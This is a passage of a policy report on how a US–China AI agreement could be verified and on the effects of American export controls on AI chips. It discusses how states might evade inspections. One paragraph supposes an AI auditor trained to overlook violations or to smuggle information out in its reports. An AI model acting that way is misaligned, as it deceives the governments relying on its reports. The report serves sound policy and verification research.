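Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why the great powers limited battleships between the world wars but not aircraft. Battleships took years to build in open dockyards, so spies could count them. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and only inspectors inside it would have known. Britain opposed such inspections because they would have shown how far its military stocks had run down, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

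Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections of presidential palaces and of the office that guarded Saddam Hussein, at a time when the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Before the 2003 war, American officials took this obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. So if China or an American company turned inspectors away from an AI laboratory, that alone would be weak evidence of cheating.

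These cases support the theory, but they do not show how often the tradeoff, rather than other causes such as domestic politics, decides the outcome. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives domestic change a larger role. She argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can make agreements possible, and that states that expect deception then take a calculated risk on intensive inspection.

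AI resembles aircraft more than battleships, because a company can use the same chips to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions. The secrets a rival most wants, model weights and training methods, are in the same buildings as the chips. If AI can suddenly speed up its own development, λ and G are large and inspectors need a high chance of detecting cheating. A workable agreement therefore needs instruments that make cheating easier to detect without revealing much else to inspectors.

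### Instruments that showed only what a treaty needed

American and Soviet negotiators faced the same problem with missiles. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, but later realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. Under a later American plan for the 1987 missile treaty, a sensor at one factory's gate would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles made there.

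Nuclear tests were harder to measure. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, but the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how to check this and had still not ratified the treaty in 1987. The Soviet Union preferred to estimate a bomb's power from ground vibrations recorded far away, while the United States preferred CORRTEX, which uses a cable buried near the bomb. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments on the surface record how fast it shortens, which shows how powerful the explosion was. Soviet officials had reason to worry that American instruments so close to a Soviet bomb might record more than its power.

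The United States and the Soviet Union settled the argument by experiment. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes how weapons scientists from both countries planned two explosions in 1988, one in Nevada in August and one at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan in September. Both sides measured both explosions on site. The centre's *JVE at Nevada Test Site* shows American crews loading 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment for the flight to Semipalatinsk. The White House concluded that the tests had demonstrated CORRTEX's "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness", according to a statement in the Reagan Library (1988). The White House was defending the method it preferred, but the two governments then agreed on procedures and ratified the treaty in 1990.

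The scientists also met their counterparts for the first time. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, considered these personal contacts the experiment's main result, more important than the measuring procedures. People can also pass on tacit knowledge through such contacts. The teams limited that risk by working on the narrow question of how powerful an explosion was, which they could answer without discussing how the bomb worked.

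The Open Skies Treaty limited the instruments themselves. Its text, published as the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), sets the sharpest picture that each type of sensor may take:

| Sensor | Finest detail allowed |
|---|---|
| Photographic and video cameras | 30 centimetres |
| Infrared scanners | 50 centimetres |
| Radar | 3 metres |

At a resolution of 30 centimetres, an analyst can tell a tank from a lorry but can't study the tank's equipment closely. A camera with finer resolution would have broken the rules of the Treaty on Open Skies. *When better resolution is not good the treaty on open skies* is a US Air Force paper on holding sensors to the agreed limits. The same sensors had to be commercially available to all members, and covers that crews could remove only from outside the aircraft kept the sensors from recording on the way to and from the observation area.

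The treaty did not let a country close any of its territory to the flights. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020) notes that the observing country gave 72 hours' notice, which left the observed country time to suspend sensitive exercises. The same notice would suit AI inspections that count chips better than those that check what the chips are computing. A company would struggle to move 10,000 installed chips in three days without anyone noticing, but it could change what they were computing in minutes.

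### What chips and electricity reveal

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they use 40 percent of their capacity. The total is

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

An inspector can estimate this without seeing the model's weights, its training data or a line of code:

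| What the inspector needs | How to get it | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Count them and check a sample of serial numbers | How much computing power the owner has |
| Running time | Read a sealed meter | When the site was busy |
| Power used | Measure the electricity supply | Roughly how hard the chips worked |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the power draw of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at about 130 megawatts, so 10,000 would draw about 13. If the meter showed 13 megawatts for 45 days and almost nothing afterwards, the chips could have done only about half the work. Power is a rough guide to the 40 percent figure, because chips can use a lot of electricity while working inefficiently. An inspector who distrusts that figure can assume full use, which gives a ceiling of 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations.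 The two sides would also need to agree on how to count operations, since an H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones.

The ceiling's usefulness depends on the agreement's limit. If an agreement banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the inspector could clear this site for the 90 days by counting chips. The draft superintelligence agreement would ban most runs above 10²⁴ operations, which the same chips could exceed in three days, so the inspector would need to know what the chips were doing.

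One way to find out, called compute accounting, is to have the owner declare all its work and subtract that from the total. But a 10% error in the estimate of 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations would be about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the draft agreement's cap. Even honest declarations may not match the total. Scher and Thiergart describe a developer who declares a run of 10²⁵ operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, because the chips repeated some calculations to save memory.

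### Four claims and ten ways to check them

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspector's task into four claims about large-scale computing:

1. The owner describes its declared work accurately.
2. That work follows the rules.
3. The declared data centres do no other large-scale work.
4. There are no large undeclared clusters.

A state that wanted to cheat would do so on the claim that inspectors checked least well, so excellent checks inside known data centres achieve little if nobody looks for hidden ones. Baker and colleagues used published research and interviews with 18 experts to identify six largely independent sets of methods that could eventually cover all four claims: features built into chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power, whistleblower programmes, interviews and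 national intelligence. They could suggest a plausible answer to every evasion they identified, but engineers have not yet built much of the equipment or tested it against attack.

The table combines their methods with others from Scher and Thiergart, whose estimates supply the times.

| Method | What it shows | What it exposes | How ready it is and how long it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who says they own which chips, and where | Size and location of computing sites | Ready; under 1 year |
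| Site inspection and cameras | Declared chips are present and stay there | Building layout, hardware, security | Ready; under 2 years for permanent checks at the gates |
| Chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is | Little else | Needs stronger security; 2 to 4 years |
| Power meters and other sensors | How hard the chips work | Patterns of activity | Needs suitable devices; 1 to 3 years |
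| Limits on connections between chips | Groups of chips can't easily train a large model together | Network layout | Close to existing technology; 1 to 2 years |
| Secure processors or data taps beside chips | What the chips compute or send each other | Potentially weights and data, if the device leaks | Needs development; 2 to 5 years |
| Records made by the chips themselves | Which programs each chip ran | The same, and perhaps chip designs | Existing security is doubtful; at least 2 years for new chips, then over 1 year to replace old ones |
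| Partial re-running of training | A declared run happened as described | Weights, data and code, inside a sealed site | Needs a site both sides trust; 1 to 6 years |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Breaches that staff know about | Other secrets staff may mention | Ready; under 1 year |
| Intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and projects | Whatever spies and satellites can find | In use already |

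Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these time estimates. They assumed that governments would push as hard as the United States did after the 11 September 2001 attacks. They also counted from the start of a serious effort, so two years later the remaining wait is shorter only for methods that someone has been developing. The American and Chinese governments have not announced a joint trial of any of the methods.

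### Finding the chips

The simplest place to start is a registry in which owners declare their chips and report every sale. Inspectors visit the declared sites and check a random sample of the chips, and cameras can then watch for chips leaving the building. Declaring the sites exposes the locations of important data centres, which an enemy could bomb, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

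Scher and Thiergart think inspectors should track chips instead of searching for secret buildings. At the time of their report, about 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts, so the 13-megawatt site in the example would not stand out. But fewer than 20 factories made the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors at those factories could record each new chip and track it until its owner destroyed it.

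This plan has two gaps. Companies already own millions of chips that nobody tracked from the factory, and inspectors would have to trace them through sales records, suppliers and staff. China is also building its own chip industry, so an agreement would need inspectors in Chinese chip factories as well as data centres. Beijing might object more strongly to the factory inspections, because the factories hold manufacturing secrets.

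A trusted server could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This reveals very little beyond the chip's rough location, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could make another machine answer in its place. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software that estimates a chip's country in this way. Customers can choose whether to install this early version, so it can't yet be used to check on an unwilling state.

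Intelligence agencies would look for sites that a registry missed. They could use satellite images, including thermal images of waste heat, and track large purchases of chips and cooling equipment. Unlike inspections, this does not require the other state's permission. But a government that finds evidence this way may be unable to share it without revealing its source, which makes it harder to persuade third countries that a breach took place.

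### Checking what the chips did

The method most like Open Skies limits what the machines can do instead of recording what they did. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to constantly exchange huge amounts of data, but a much smaller group can answer customers on its own and send out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code.

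At the speed used in the earlier example, a group of 128 chips would perform about 4 × 10²³ operations in 90 days and would need more than seven months to reach 10²⁴. The owner could still serve customers with all 10,000 chips. The arrangement would become less reliable if developers learned to train large models over slow connections, which researchers are trying to do for commercial reasons.

Sensors are more useful if inspectors know what normal work looks like. An operator could run its usual permitted programs while inspectors briefly checked the code and recorded the chips' power use and network traffic. Afterwards they would need only the sensor readings, and would ask to see the code again if the pattern changed. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this could work within two years, but they do not know how stable the patterns would be.

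To check a declared training run in detail, inspectors could repeat a small part of it:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each saved copy. The fingerprint is a short code that would change if the copy did, but nobody can work out the weights from it.
2. After training, the inspectors choose some stretches of the run at random.
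3. A separate computer loads the copy from the start of each stretch, repeats the training with the same data and settings, and compares the result with the next saved copy.
4. The inspectors learn only whether the two match closely enough.

Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and the inspectors repeat 20 of them, or 2 percent. For the run in the earlier example, this would take 500 chips about 36 days. If the developer falsified 10 percent of the stretches, the inspectors have an 88 percent chance of choosing at least one falsified stretch, but the chance falls to 18 percent if it falsified only 1 percent. The method is therefore much better at detecting large falsifications than small ones, and it cannot reveal a second run that the developer never declared.

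The computer that repeats the training must hold the developer's most valuable secrets without belonging to either side alone. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side supply and guard the machines, while the inspected side controls the building around them and everything that leaves it. The machines could then take in large amounts of data while releasing only a short answer. Two governments that distrust each other could set this up with guards, searches and shielded walls, without waiting for perfectly secure chips.

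The most complete record would come from the chips. Each chip could sign a certificate stating which program it ran and on what data. Some chips already have security features that could support this, and the British AI Security Institute has used such features in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But the partners in that trial were willing, and a government with a large budget and physical possession of the chips would be much harder to guard against. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official certification. Baker and colleagues calculate that if existing AI chips proved too weak, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

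Devices beside the chips avoid some of this cost because technicians can add them to existing machines. The best-known design, called a FlexHEG, puts a secure processor and the AI chip inside a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. The processor can check the chip's work and report only whether that work followed the rules. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years. Engineers would then need to make and install very large numbers of the devices, and both governments would have to trust the result.

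### People who know

Hundreds of people contribute to a leading model. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 300 people had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a breach within a year, the chance that at least one would report one would be 95 percent. With 20 people, the chance would be only 18 percent, and a government could choose those 20 for their loyalty.

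Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly meet all the relevant staff in private, so that a meeting does not mark anyone as an informant. The two sides would agree on the questions beforehand to protect other secrets, and rewards could encourage people to speak. These programmes need no new technology. They also help protect the technical methods, because tampering with chips or sensors requires people, who could report it.

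Relying on informants would probably work less well in China, where they run greater risks. It will also become somewhat less useful everywhere as AI does more of the work of building AI, because a secret project will need fewer people. Construction workers, electricians and managers would still know about a large data centre, but they might not know what its computers were doing.

### Better methods make a fixed limit looser

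The draft superintelligence agreement relies on an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. If that is right, then after three years about 370 chips could match a result that once took 10,000. If each chip used as much power as an H100, together they would draw about half a megawatt. Scher and Thiergart suggest 1 megawatt as a possible threshold for registering a data centre, so a site capable of matching that result could fall below it.

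Governments could lower the limit every year, but they would then have to inspect many more sites, including ordinary businesses and universities. The draft agreement's ban on research into better methods would avoid this, but compliance would be much harder to check than the number of chips. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can keep an ability out of reach for ever. They would use inspection to watch the most advanced systems and gain time to prepare defences, such as fixing vulnerable software, before the same abilities become cheap. On that view, a limit that works for three years can still be useful.

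### Promises that leave no physical trace

Some commitments concern what people do with software, and one computer may be enough to break them. A state could promise to delete a model's weights, but inspectors who watched it delete one copy could not know whether another existed. The American and Chinese promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons is just as hard to check.

Promises about a model's behaviour are easier to check if the company that owns the model cooperates. Inspectors could test the model inside a sealed computing environment, then compare its digital fingerprint with that of the model the company offers to customers. Scher and Thiergart expect this to take one to four years. A match would prove that the company had released the model that inspectors tested, but that model could still be unsafe, because it may have abilities that the tests fail to bring out.

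AI systems might eventually do some of this inspection. An AI auditor could read a company's code, investigate anything odd and report only its conclusion. Its operators could then erase its memory, which they can't do with a human inspector. Both governments would first have to trust the same auditor, and each would worry that the other had trained it to overlook something or to smuggle information out in its reports.

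### Equipment that neither side trusts

The inspecting state fears that a monitoring device will report whatever its host wants. The inspected state fears that the device will spy on it or let the other side switch off its data centres. Pakistan had a similar fear about American nuclear locks, and an AI monitoring device would be harder to examine than a lock because it contains complex chips and software.

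Baker and colleagues recommend simple devices with published designs, no internet connection and a strict limit on how much data can leave them. After manufacture, each side would choose some devices at random and take them apart. If 5 devices in a batch of 100 contained a hidden change, a side that dismantled 30 would have an 84 percent chance of picking at least one of the five, though its engineers would still have to recognise the change.

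The most controversial devices would stop a chip from working unless it had a current licence. They would enforce a limit as well as check it, but they would also give whoever issued the licences power over another country's economy. One compromise would let the inspected state issue its own licences while inspectors monitored every one, so that inspectors could detect a breach without being able to shut down any chips.

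An international agency could reduce suspicion by reporting only whether a state had complied. Coe and Vaynman warn that this works only if the agency can keep secrets. American intelligence infiltrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq. This confirmed Iraqi fears and gave other states a reason to distrust such teams.

### Which commitments are checkable

| When | Commitment | How to check it |
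|---|---|---|
| Now, or within about a year if both sides grant access | A declared site holds a stated number of chips | Inspectors count them |
| | A site has stopped work | Power meters and cameras |
| | A site has stayed below a limit close to its full capacity | Chip count and running time |
| After some years of work | A large data centre only serves customers | Limited connections, sensors, secure devices |
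| | A company trained a model as it declared | Partial re-running at a sealed site |
| | The released model is the one inspectors tested | Digital fingerprints and secure chips |
| | Nearly all advanced chips are in known places | Factory inspections and tracking |
| Perhaps never with confidence | Nobody is secretly working on better training methods | Mostly informants and intelligence |
| | A state has deleted every copy of a model | No known method |
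| | No small group is misusing a model in private | Mostly informants and intelligence |
| | A human will make every decision to use nuclear weapons | Partial evidence from procedures and training |

Inspectors could check commitments on chip numbers soonest, and these checks would also expose the least, since a chip count reveals neither weights nor methods. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, there is room for a deal on these commitments. Room for a deal on what large data centres compute depends on equipment that engineers still have to finish and test. A treaty that required such checks from the start could not take effect for some years, so there is reason to start the engineering before governments agree on a limit.

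The two governments could repeat the approach of 1988 on a small scale. Each would offer one older data centre that held no important secrets. Teams from both countries would count the chips, measure the power for a month and estimate the operations performed, and the owner would then reveal its own records. If the estimates were within a few percent, negotiators would know how tight a limit they could enforce, but if they were wrong by half, negotiators would find out before relying on them. Each side could also ask its own security officers to list everything else a rival could have noticed, to learn what the inspection might have exposed.

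## What export controls have achieved and what they cost cooperation

American export controls have kept a great deal of computing power out of China, but they have also given China a reason to build chips that the United States cannot withhold or easily count. AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, as saying that the company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls. Chinese companies designed about half of the AI chips that Chinese data centres bought in the first half of 2026.

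### Scores, licences and machines

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence mainly by a score called total processing performance, or TPP. This is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score. Since 2023, a data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more has needed a licence for China.

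Chips that require an export licence can still be sold if officials approve the sale. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse nearly every application, while under case-by-case review they may approve one that meets their conditions. The US government can therefore allow or block chip sales to China by changing the review policy, without changing the list of controlled chips.

Controls on chipmaking machines depend more on allies. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that use light to print the finest patterns on silicon, and the Dutch government has never let it sell them to China. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan also began to require licences for some less advanced equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended American controls to more machines, including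 foreign ones that rely on American technology. It exempted the Netherlands and Japan because they run their own controls.

Those controls have gaps. Chinese chipmakers stocked up on older machines and accounted for almost half of ASML's machine sales in the first half of 2024. Some US senators want to force both allies to match American restrictions, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

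### From the first controls to the H200

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chips that combined high performance with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions of its chips with slower connections, and DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 of them. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection-speed test, so these versions were restricted too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 percent of the H100's processing performance. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer.

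The Biden administration had meanwhile tried to require export licenses for advanced chips worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also restricted exports of some advanced closed models' weights for the first time. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

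In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has the H100's processor and more memory. He said 25 percent would go to the US government, ArcaMax reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. Officials would review applications case by case for chips that scored below 21,000 for processing performance and stayed under a limit on memory speed. A seller could ship China no more than half as many units of a chip as it had shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory had to test each shipment, and the Chinese buyer had to screen anyone using the chips remotely.

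### The rule of November 2026

Licence requirements already applied to Chinese companies abroad, as CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains. A Chinese company needed American permission to buy H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian or Singaporean company.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts this rental. It requires a licence for chips going to any data centre outside the United States that supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. Officials will judge applications case by case, and systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

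Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s, across one data centre or a group of linked ones. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed in the last section, 760 H100s would need about five months to match the computation behind DeepSeek's R1. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips for a good deal of research, but not enough to train a frontier model quickly.

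The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt in those five countries if the required reports are filed.

Press accounts of the rule differ from its official text. ABC News reported on 16 November that the rule had taken effect immediately, but the text says it took effect on publication, on 19 November. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes restrictions on data centres in embargoed countries, but the rule covers data centres "wherever located" that serve companies from those countries. The article also applies a 90-day deadline to pending chip sales, whereas the rule applies it to data centres that already serve such companies, which have until 17 February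 2027 to obtain a licence.

The rule formally repealed the Biden administration's framework, including its specific control on model weights, which nobody had enforced. American export policy now concentrates on the machines that run AI.

### How much computing power China has

In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will make about 6 million. Huawei's best chip this year has about a seventh of the throughput of Nvidia's B300 and half that of the H100, which went on sale in 2022. In total, Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

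Somala and Bye attribute much of this to chipmaking machines. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot pack transistors as densely as Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC, because export controls deny it the most advanced machines for printing chips. Somala and Bye doubt that China will make its own before 2030. Huawei is compensating by making larger chips and wiring thousands of them together, which raises costs and slows communication between chips. This is the clearest evidence that the controls work, because it links a specific shortage to a machine that China has been unable to buy.

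China has more computing power than Huawei's output alone provides, since its companies also use imported, smuggled and rented chips. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the total American advantage at about seven to one, while Parrack puts it at nine to one.

The controls' effect on Chinese models is harder to measure. Wang thinks American models lead by six to nine months, a range that several senators also cited in November, and estimates based on open-weight models range from three to ten months. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, as in the estimate behind the draft superintelligence treaty, a developer with a seventh of its rival's computing power would need about 21 months of better methods to catch up. Chinese developers are closer than that. Distillation and published research may explain part of the difference. American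 companies also divide their country's chips among several competing laboratories and a huge number of customers, which may explain some of it too.

Chinese developers have complained about the chip shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In late 2025 DeepSeek wrote that its V3.2 model had less world knowledge than the best closed models because it was trained with less computing power. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power. These statements are fairly good evidence that the shortage has held developers back, though they have some reason to blame it for a weaker model. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists the immaturity of Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation,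 alongside the controls, as reasons Chinese models may fall behind.

### Smuggled and rented chips

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Court cases confirm a much smaller number. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips.

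The best-known open case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating possible diversion in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, American agents inspected its premises with Singaporean police, and the Justice Department took over the criminal inquiry. Singapore's government has confirmed it also investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia.

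According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, on 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its Entity List of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods. More than a year passed between the inspection and the listing, which shows how slow enforcement can be. These events do not establish how many chips reached China, and the criminal investigation has not yet produced a verdict.

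Chinese companies probably got more computing power from renting than from smuggling, and much of the renting was legal before November. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that cites the *South China Morning Post*, says China will get computing power equal to 1 million H100s from foreign data centres in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Huawei's total chip output in 2026 would equal about 750,000 H100s, by Somala and Bye's figures. If both estimates are right, Chinese companies rent more computing power abroad than Huawei adds in a year, and the November rule threatens a large part of their supply.

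Its effect should begin to show after the February deadline. American companies are cracking down on distillation at the same time, so a Chinese slowdown in 2027 could come from either that crackdown or lost computing power. If ByteDance, which reportedly doesn't distil its rivals' models, falls behind too, lost computing power is the more likely cause.

### The case for selling chips

People who want to sell China more chips argue that the sales would help American companies pay for developing better ones. They also argue that Chinese developers would remain dependent on American technology, which Washington could withhold in a crisis, and that Huawei would improve more slowly because it would have fewer customers. The Trump administration adds that the chips on sale are generations behind the newest, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026).

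This last claim compares the H200 with other American chips, but a Chinese developer's alternative is Huawei's best chip, and the H200 is about twice as fast as that. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that China would probably overtake the United States if Nvidia could sell there freely (Nextgov, *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200*, 2026).

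Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports on records that Mast's committee released in November. They show that officials approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips that companies had asked to send to China. At $30,000 each, the approved chips would sell for about $26 billion, and a 25 percent share would give the US government $6.6 billion. If all of them were H200s, they would add more computing power than Huawei's total output for 2026. The approved buyers include Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. The Pentagon lists all four as Chinese military companies, though it added some only after they got their licences.

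But most of these chips may never have been shipped. The records describe the licences as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Reuters reports that Bessent also described a "paucity" of H200 orders. Beijing was already encouraging companies to use Chinese chips when Trump allowed the sales, according to AP. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that Chinese buyers avoid American chips even where licences exist, and that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Huawei chips at a single site in Inner Mongolia.

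This weakens the argument about dependence, because Washington cannot make China depend on chips that China declines to buy. The H20 episode probably weakened it further, since Chinese buyers who saw Washington stop sales in the spring and resume them in the summer have good reason to find another supplier. Some dependence remains. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese companies now supply more than half of their home market, but Nvidia still leads in training frontier models.

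Whether selling American chips to China would slow Huawei depends on what limits Huawei's production. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in the first half of 2026, about 530,000 fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000, an increase of 86 percent, according to figures from the research company IDC relayed in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). The controls have helped Huawei win customers. But if Huawei already sells every chip that SMIC can make, imported American chips would add to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's output. Sales could slow Huawei only if it had chips it could not sell, or if its engineers learned less because fewer developers used its software.

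Rhodium has compared two scenarios. In one, Washington lets Chinese companies rent computing power, but only through large American cloud companies. In the other, it enforces strict controls on rental and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows Rhodium's estimates of how many times more computing power the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese companies could use.

| American policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
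|---|---|---|
| Rental through American companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

If those who favour sales are entirely right, and open access keeps Chinese production slow while strict controls make it grow quickly, the American advantage is five to one under either policy. If policy affects Chinese production less than that, strict controls leave the United States further ahead. But the estimate stops at 2030, and the argument for sales is mostly about later years, when a Chinese industry that had matured without American customers or suppliers might be beyond anyone's control.

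Supervised rental is better than selling chips outright. An American cloud company can measure what a Chinese customer uses and cut it off within minutes, whereas a chip shipped to China will work for years even if Washington changes its policy. Rental would still shrink the lead, and Beijing might discourage it as it has discouraged buying the H200.

### Costs to allies and partners

Singapore belongs to both the international network of AI safety institutes and Pax Silica. It is now also one of the five countries whose companies need American permission to buy advanced chips. American companies are exempt, so a Singaporean data-centre operator faces a delay that an American competitor in Singapore does not. The new rule also includes a warning that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

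Washington has been more generous to some autocracies. Two leading Democrats object in *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*, from the Office of Rep. Meeks, that officials had approved about $1 billion of advanced chips for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia despite both countries' close relations with China. A partner could reasonably conclude that access depends more on its standing with the White House than on how well it guards its chips. On 20 November President Trump said, "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries", then added that he had not yet briefed his officials on this.

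These disputes matter to safety work because allies do most of the joint testing. Britain's agreement with the United States has already shown that a trade quarrel can interrupt that testing.

### Whether controls have stopped safety talks

There is little evidence that export controls end talks. The United States tightened its chip rules in October 2023, but China still attended the Bletchley summit two weeks later, and in mid-November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold the AI talks that took place in Geneva. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the November 2026 rule took effect, even though China denounced the American controls as "economic coercion".

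Beijing sometimes breaks off talks in protest. It suspended climate and military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and suspended arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to the island. But it has responded to chip controls mostly with economic measures, such as restricting exports of gallium, germanium and rare earths, which foreign chipmakers and other manufacturers need.

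The two years without an official AI dialogue after Geneva are harder to interpret. The United States issued its large package of machine controls in December 2024, about two weeks after the two presidents' statement on nuclear weapons. But the American government changed the following month and a trade war began soon afterwards, and either could explain the lack of talks. The controls may also have kept the talks shallow without stopping them.

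The controls give Washington some bargaining power, which it has so far used mostly to win trade concessions. In September 2025 the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half-owned by listed ones. China responded in October with sweeping licence requirements for rare earths. In November each side suspended its new measure for a year, so the United States had exchanged a control for access to minerals. There is no public case of it exchanging one for a commitment on AI safety, and Sheehan thinks it should refuse to make such an exchange.

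The wish for good relations with China can also weaken the controls. ABC News reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed action on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. If so, such delays may be a greater technology transfer risk than what officials say in a safety dialogue, since a year of uninterrupted chip diversion could give China far more than an incident notice would.

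### Chips that others can count

Export controls produce some of the records that a chip registry would need. Licence applications list buyers and quantities. Under the November rule, data centres have to find out who owns and controls their customers, and sellers have to report some shipments that go to American companies in the five listed countries. Inspectors could start from these records instead of building the registry entirely from owners' declarations.

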